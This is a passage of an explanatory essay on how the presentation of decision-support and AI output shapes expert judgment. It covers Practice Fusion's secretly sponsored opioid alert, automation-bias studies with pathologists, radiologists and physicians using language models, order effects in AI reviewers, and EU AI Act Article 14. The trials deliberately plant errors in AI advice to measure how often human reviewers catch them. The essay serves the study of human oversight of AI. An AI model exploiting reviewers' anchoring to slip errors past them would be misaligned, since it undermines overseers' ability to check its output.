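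### Did prescribing change?

In December 2016 Practice Fusion told its client that there had been "a general shift" from immediate-release to extended-release opioids since the alert began. This is weak evidence because the company had an interest in pleasing its client and less than five months of data, and neither court document describes a comparison group for the claim.

The admission that clinicians who received the alert prescribed more of these drugs is not much stronger evidence that the alert increased prescribing. The second and third messages appeared only for patients in pain, so clinicians who treat many such patients would see more alerts and prescribe more opioids even if the alerts had no effect. The admitted facts include no figure for the difference. Prosecutors relied on the same comparison when they attributed tens of thousands of additional prescriptions to the alert.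 Even 90,000 additional prescriptions would be only about one for every 2,600 of the 230 million alerts.

The two companies presented a poster that seemed to show the opposite, with the share of care plans that included opioid therapy falling from 33.1% to 20.2%. But they counted plans, not prescriptions, and did not consider extended-release drugs separately. Clinicians who received the alert also recorded many more plans, so the number that included opioids could have risen while their share fell. For example, if the total had doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, the number with opioids would have risen from 331 to 404.

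*The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision* (Li and Zhou, 2025) provides better evidence. It compares 5,401 physicians who had adopted Practice Fusion's software before the alert existed with about 52,000 physicians in the same areas and specialties who used other systems. The table shows the average number of Medicare claims per physician per year for long-acting opioids, the category that includes extended-release drugs.

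| | 2013–2015 | 2016–2018 | 2019–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion | 16.2 | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| Other systems | 17.5 | 13.9 | 8.7 |

Between the first two periods, prescribing fell by 15% among physicians with Practice Fusion and by 21% in the other group. After adjustment, Li and Zhou estimate that the alert increased long-acting opioid claims by 5.9%, or about 0.8 claims per physician per year. Claims for short-acting opioids, antibiotics and antipsychotics did not clearly rise, so Practice Fusion's physicians had not simply begun prescribing more of everything.

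This estimate also makes the prosecutors' number plausible. An extra 0.8 claims a year for each of 5,401 physicians comes to about 13,000 over three years. The sample covers only Medicare patients and a small share of the 97,000 clinicians the alert had reached by November 2016.

After Practice Fusion removed the alert, the estimated difference grew to 11.6%. Li and Zhou think physicians had formed a habit. They found similar results among physicians who had moved to a new city, which makes it less likely that patients already dependent on opioids caused the increase by returning for more. But Practice Fusion's users may also have been slower than others to cut back for reasons unrelated to the alert. For instance, a free system might have attracted smaller practices.

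Such a difference in trends would be hard to rule out with only three years of data from before the alert. In the researchers' own test, the result stayed significant at the 5% level only if any later divergence between the groups was no more than three-quarters of the largest one before the alert. The data also don't show which physicians saw the alert. The alert most likely had a small effect on the average physician, but the evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would provide.

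Experience with these drugs may have offered some protection. The estimated effect was about 18% for physicians with no long-acting opioid claims in 2015 and fell to zero for those with about three. This resembles the result for auditors who knew the steel industry. However, physicians who had prescribed the most also had the most room to cut back, whichever software they used, and none of the variables listed for this analysis accounts for that.

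### Why the physicians could not discount the advice

The pain alert differed from well-meant changes to defaults in its designers' aims and in how they judged success. The researchers in the Bronx checked whether patients came back for more opioids. For the pain alert, according to notes from the first planning call, success meant "increased prescriptions" of the client's drugs, though the notes added "appropriately" in capital letters. Secrecy was not unique to the alert, since the researchers in California did not tell prescribers about their new opioid defaults either.

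The companies also had reason to reconsider the alert. In Practice Fusion's own data, discussed at a meeting in December 2016, only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids had less pain, the lowest share for any group of drugs it examined. These may have been the patients whose pain was hardest to treat, so the figure does not prove that the drugs worked poorly. At the same meeting, a lawyer for the client said that the alert had not had proper legal review and considered pausing it, but it ran for more than two years after that.

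Physicians had no sign that the alert served a drug company's interests. Practice Fusion had proposed "unbranded" clinical messages, and Li and Zhou write that the alert looked like impartial medical information. The card players studied by Altmann and colleagues could discount a default from someone with conflicting interests because they knew about the conflict. A physician who believed the alert was neutral clinical advice had no reason to discount it. Knowing more about pain might have helped her reject an unsuitable drug, but she could not have used that knowledge to work out who had paid for the alert.

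Naming the sponsor on the screen would have given physicians a reason for caution. Li and Zhou found that the lasting increase in prescribing was smaller in states where people searched online for Practice Fusion more often after the settlement. This suggests that awareness helps, although those states may have differed in other ways. But a busy physician who saw the sponsor's name would still not have known which recommendations the designers had left out. An independent reviewer could have compared the menu with the CDC guidelines before any patient was affected.

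## Experts who review the output of AI systems

When an AI system drafts a diagnosis or a report, a professional usually makes the final decision, and the way the draft is presented may influence it. Suppose a pathologist has to estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are cancerous. If the software has already entered 40%, that number is the default, and it can anchor her estimate even if she changes it. If the software ranks five possible diagnoses, she may favor the first partly because of its position. A written summary, like a referral letter, has to order and word its findings, so it can cause order and framing effects. If approving the draft takes one click and rejecting it requires an explanation, agreement becomes the default.

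Unlike most hospital defaults, an AI system's answer is specific to the patient. A default of 20 tablets is the same for every injury, while an AI system's estimate of 40% is based on the patient's own tissue sample and may well be right, so agreeing with it is often sensible. Automation bias means accepting a machine's wrong output when the person would have decided correctly without it. To measure it, researchers need to know both the right answer and what the expert would have decided alone.

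### Pathologists and a percentage on the screen

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Fifteen participants had more than 15 years' experience. Pathologists make such estimates by eye because counting the cells takes too long. Errors matter because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells.

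The experts first judged all the images alone. After a two-week break, they judged the same images again with a real AI system that showed its own percentage and marked the cells it had detected. They saw its actual output, which was highly accurate on about half the images and had substantial errors on the rest. In each round, the experts had a 10-second countdown for half the images.

The AI system made the experts more accurate overall. Their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The round with AI always came second, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

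The researchers counted cases of automation bias by checking whether each estimate of the share of tumour cells was on the same side of 25% as the true value, since one common genetic test needs at least that share. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (about 7%), an expert who had been on the right side alone switched to the wrong side, matching the AI system. In 29 others, an expert switched from the wrong side to the right side, again matching the AI system. By this measure the switches did slightly more harm than good, even though the estimates became more accurate on average.

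The 7% understates how easily a wrong value misled the experts, because it is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI system was right. But some of the 38 switches may have had nothing to do with AI. A pathologist who estimates 24% today may well estimate 27% two weeks later, and no group judged the images twice without AI, which would have shown how often this happens.

The researchers also measured anchoring. Among experts with the same first estimate, those who saw an AI value 10 points higher gave a final estimate about 4.4 points higher. That slope of 0.44 is more than twice the 0.19 tablets per default tablet in the California opioid trial, but it probably exaggerates the AI system's influence. If the true share is 40% and an expert first says 20%, a second look alone would probably bring her closer to 40%. An accurate AI value would also be near 40%, so her final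 estimate would be related to the AI value even if she had never seen it.

Moving towards the AI value can be reasonable. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that people should generally give good independent advice about half the weight, but on average move only about 30% of the way towards it. But the experts also moved towards AI values that were less accurate than their own first estimates, though not as far.

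Automation bias occurred in 19 cases with time pressure and 19 without, but time pressure increased the weight experts gave the AI value from 0.41 to 0.48. These errors were also larger under time pressure (27.8 points on average, compared with 19.4), but with so few cases this difference could easily be due to chance.

More experienced participants seemed to rely less on the AI system. The researchers scored reliance from 0 for ignoring the AI value to 1 for adopting it, and the average was 0.51. The score fell by about 0.06 for each step up through four bands of experience, so the most experienced group would score about 0.18 lower than the least experienced, which had only two people. But the score ignores the direction of a change. An expert who first says 20%, sees an AI value of 40% and then says 15% has moved away from the AI value but still scores 0.17. People whose estimates vary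 more from day to day will therefore tend to score higher, so the less experienced participants may have been less consistent rather than more reliant on the AI system.

### Wrong advice from language models

Language models such as ChatGPT can give a wrong answer in fluent prose and support it with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included instruction on evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

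Physicians who received error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

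But the trial had no group without access to AI, so part of the gap may reflect good advice that the second group never received, rather than bad advice overturning correct judgments. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* suggests that wrong advice itself also does harm. In its simulated diagnostic study with 223 healthcare professionals, incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy well below what people achieved unaided.

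In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they saw the answer chosen by CORA, a system in which a language model answers from guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used. The physicians judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

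The table covers the decisions in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both.

| | Decisions | Physician's final answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | 171 | 110 (64%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | 48 | 31 (65%) |

In the second row, physicians gave up a correct answer 17 times. That is 2% of all 736 decisions, but 35% of the 48 in which CORA could have misled them. The 7% in the pathology experiment is also a share of all decisions, so it is not comparable to the 35%.

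The physicians would have done better if they had accepted all of CORA's answers unread. They started with 521 right answers out of 736. Accepting everything would have lost 48 of those and gained 171, for a total of 644 (87.5%). The physicians lost more by rejecting good advice (61 decisions) than by accepting bad advice (17). But a reviewer who approves everything catches no errors, so average accuracy is a poor measure of how well a person checks an AI system.

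When CORA gave a wrong answer, the physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 decisions where they thought none of the cited passages supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage on the right topic can make a wrong answer look well founded. But the researchers did not vary the citations at random, and physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it.

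### Experience as a protection against wrong advice

The clearest figures by level of experience come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

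| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to give the right rating, but they were still wrong more than half the time. Seniority helped much more clearly here than in the studies of auditors and philosophers. Radiologists may later learn from a biopsy whether they were right, so the result fits the idea that experience helps most when people get feedback.

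In other diagnostic tasks, clinicians are also more accurate when the system's advice is right. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians who used a decision support system diagnosed correctly 62.5% of the time when its suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They tended to feel more confident with the system than without it, but their confidence was not related to whether its suggestion was right.

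All these experiments used written cases or images, but a trial in working clinics found no such influence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes that physicians wrote with and without help from a large language model (LLM) chatbot. A statistical classifier could barely tell them apart, and the recorded diagnoses, tests and treatments did not clearly differ. This is some evidence that physicians were not copying the chatbot's assessments. However, the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually reached the same conclusions as the physicians, and the comparison did not separately examine cases in which the chatbot was wrong.

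### Changing the form of the advice

Most of these studies test whether experts accept wrong content, which is a separate question from whether the arrangement of true content affects their decisions. A physician could spot every false statement in an AI summary and still reach a different decision depending on which true finding came first.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of arrangement. The researchers randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, and gave them all the same 20 cases. The table shows how often GPT-4 was right, how much its advice raised the radiologists' accuracy, and how often their diagnosis matched GPT-4's when GPT-4 was wrong.

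| Form of advice | GPT-4 right | Gain over working alone | Same diagnosis as GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses, most likely first | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was clearly larger than chance would explain. The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists spot mistakes, and that a list of five diagnoses made them less likely to think of one that wasn't on it.

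The 63–80% is weaker evidence for the influence of first place on a list than it appears, because the radiologists faced different errors depending on the format of GPT-4's output. GPT-4 was wrong on seven of the 20 cases when it produced a list, on five when it gave one diagnosis and on four when it reasoned step by step. Some radiologists may also have reached the same wrong diagnosis without the list.

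Spitzer and colleagues also looked only at cases where GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format. On these cases, radiologists who saw the list scored 95.8%, those who saw the reasoning scored 94.0%, and those who saw a single diagnosis scored 89.6%. Scores this high suggest that GPT-4 was right in nearly all of these cases, so they are little evidence of how a list affects people when GPT-4 is wrong. Researchers could test the effect of order directly by showing every radiologist the same five diagnoses in shuffled order.

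In other studies, explanations have not protected physicians from misleading or biased AI advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who received a misleading answer often failed to improve or did worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not help. These estimates are very imprecise. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

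Designers can also change when advice appears. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared two sequences with 70 US physicians. One group read GPT-4's analysis of a case before giving their own, and the other group gave theirs first. Both then saw a table comparing the two analyses. Average scores were 85% with AI first, 82% with AI second and 75% for physicians using conventional resources alone.

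The 3-point difference between the sequences could be due to chance (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). If these physicians were anchoring on GPT-4, that may have helped them, because GPT-4 alone scored about 87%. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice, so the trial does not show which sequence is safer when the advice is bad.

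The wording of an AI system's advice can also affect decisions. Adam and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, asked clinicians and laypeople whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health emergency. Some participants received advice from an AI system that was biased against African American and Muslim men. Both clinicians' and laypeople's decisions became biased when the advice was an instruction to call the police, but stayed unbiased when the system only flagged a risk of violence. The instruction also contained a recommendation, which the flag did not, so this is not a pure framing effect.

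A recent trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tried to improve how AI advice is presented. In it, 72 physicians with AI training received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating based on three other language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (1.4 to 13.9). The colours may have drawn attention to doubtful answers, but the ratings also gave the physicians new information, as a second opinion would, and the trial did not separate these two effects.

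### How far hospital and audit evidence can fill the gap

Few studies have directly tested how the arrangement of AI output affects reviewers. The best guide to how it might affect them is research on ordinary hospital screens and audits, partly because the tasks are similar. A physician who signs an order drafted by AI is doing much the same thing as one who leaves a box ticked, and clinicians cancelled fewer than 10% of the default palliative care orders. An auditor reading an AI summary of a long file faces the same problem that Koch and colleagues studied, in which the order of eight paragraphs changed experienced auditors' estimates by about 12 points. Whoever chooses the layout may also have a commercial interest in the result, as at Practice Fusion.

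Findings about defaults may not apply to experts who review AI output, because reviewers know their job is to find mistakes, whereas a prescriber who sees a default of 20 tablets is only trying to finish an order. Defaults may also work best when physicians have no strong preference, and most will care more about a missed cancer than about a few extra tablets. A reviewer who catches several bad answers can also learn to distrust the system, while a prescriber gets no such warning from a fixed default. But if the system is reliable, a reviewer who has approved hundreds of good answers may stop reading them closely. Van den Berge and colleagues found no sign of this among medical residents, but they tested a run of only four correct suggestions.

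Preselection and order probably influence reviewers in the same direction as they influence prescribers and auditors. The size of the effect is much harder to predict, since changing a default moved decisions by 7.6 points in the Bronx opioid trial and by 58 points for heart monitoring.

As an illustration, suppose that preselecting "approve" raised approvals by 7.6 percentage points, or 76 extra approvals in 1,000 reviews. If the AI system was wrong in 5% of cases and the shift was the same for right and wrong output, about 72 of the extra approvals would be for correct output and about four for errors that reviewers would otherwise have rejected. Whether the default is worthwhile depends on how much harm an approved error does and how much time a needless rejection wastes.

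### Would an AI reviewer do better?

A hospital could also have a second AI system check the first, but this would help only if the second system were less sensitive to presentation than a person. In *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede (2024) gave ChatGPT the cases from five experiments in which 265 medical residents took part. These experiments included the one on misleading details with 72 physicians, which Mason and colleagues also describe.

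| Misleading detail | Residents correct | ChatGPT 4.0 correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 58% |
| At the beginning | 39% | 25% |
| At the end | 44% | 34% |

Both ChatGPT and the residents did worst when the detail came at the beginning of the case. ChatGPT's accuracy fell by 33 points and the residents' by 15, though the overall difference between the two was not statistically significant. In two other experiments, residents' accuracy fell by about 15 points after they saw a case or an article about a disease that resembled the correct diagnosis, while ChatGPT's did not change. ChatGPT may therefore be less easily influenced than a physician by the previous patient, but at least as easily influenced by how the current case is written.

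In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how the order of evidence affects GPT models, using six simplified criminal cases from Polish courts. In the original experiment, legal professionals and laypeople rated a defendant's guilt higher when the incriminating evidence came last. Bessis and colleagues ran 720 trials for each combination of model and instructions, presenting the evidence in random order. The order clearly affected GPT-4o's ratings and had a smaller effect on those of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Asking for an interim rating halfway through also changed the final rating. Instructions that emphasised legal expertise, careful deliberation or explicit justification did not reliably remove these effects.

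Newer models may be even less sensitive to the order of evidence, but the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 does not guarantee it. Bessis and colleagues also cite studies in which a model's answer to a multiple-choice question depended on the position of the options. The wording of a patient's account can matter too. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, all six models tested became markedly less accurate when simulated patients described their problems in a biased way, while conversation alone made little difference.

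An AI reviewer can also anchor on the opinion it is supposed to check. Everett and colleagues examined 58 of their cases and found that GPT-4's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician went first, compared with 3% when GPT-4 went first. A physician might mistake this agreement for independent confirmation when the model has partly repeated her own view. Designers could avoid this by having the model finish its analysis before it receives hers.

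AI reviewers have one practical advantage over physicians, who will remember a case they have seen. A hospital can give a model the same file twice, in opposite orders, and the model will have no memory of the first reading. If the two answers differ, the hospital can send the case to a person. This would catch judgments that depend on order, but not errors that the model makes both times.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

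Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The system must also enable them to remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias, especially when it provides information or recommendations for human decisions. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

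These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the act lists, such as triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Knowing about AI's faults may not protect reviewers much on its own. The physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about AI and its faults, but planted errors still lowered their scores. Article 14 sets no limit on how many wrong outputs a reviewer may approve, and it does not mention preselected answers or the order of information. Before selling a system, a provider could plant known errors and count how many of them reviewers catch. It could also show different reviewers the same true findings in different orders to test whether the order affects their decisions.
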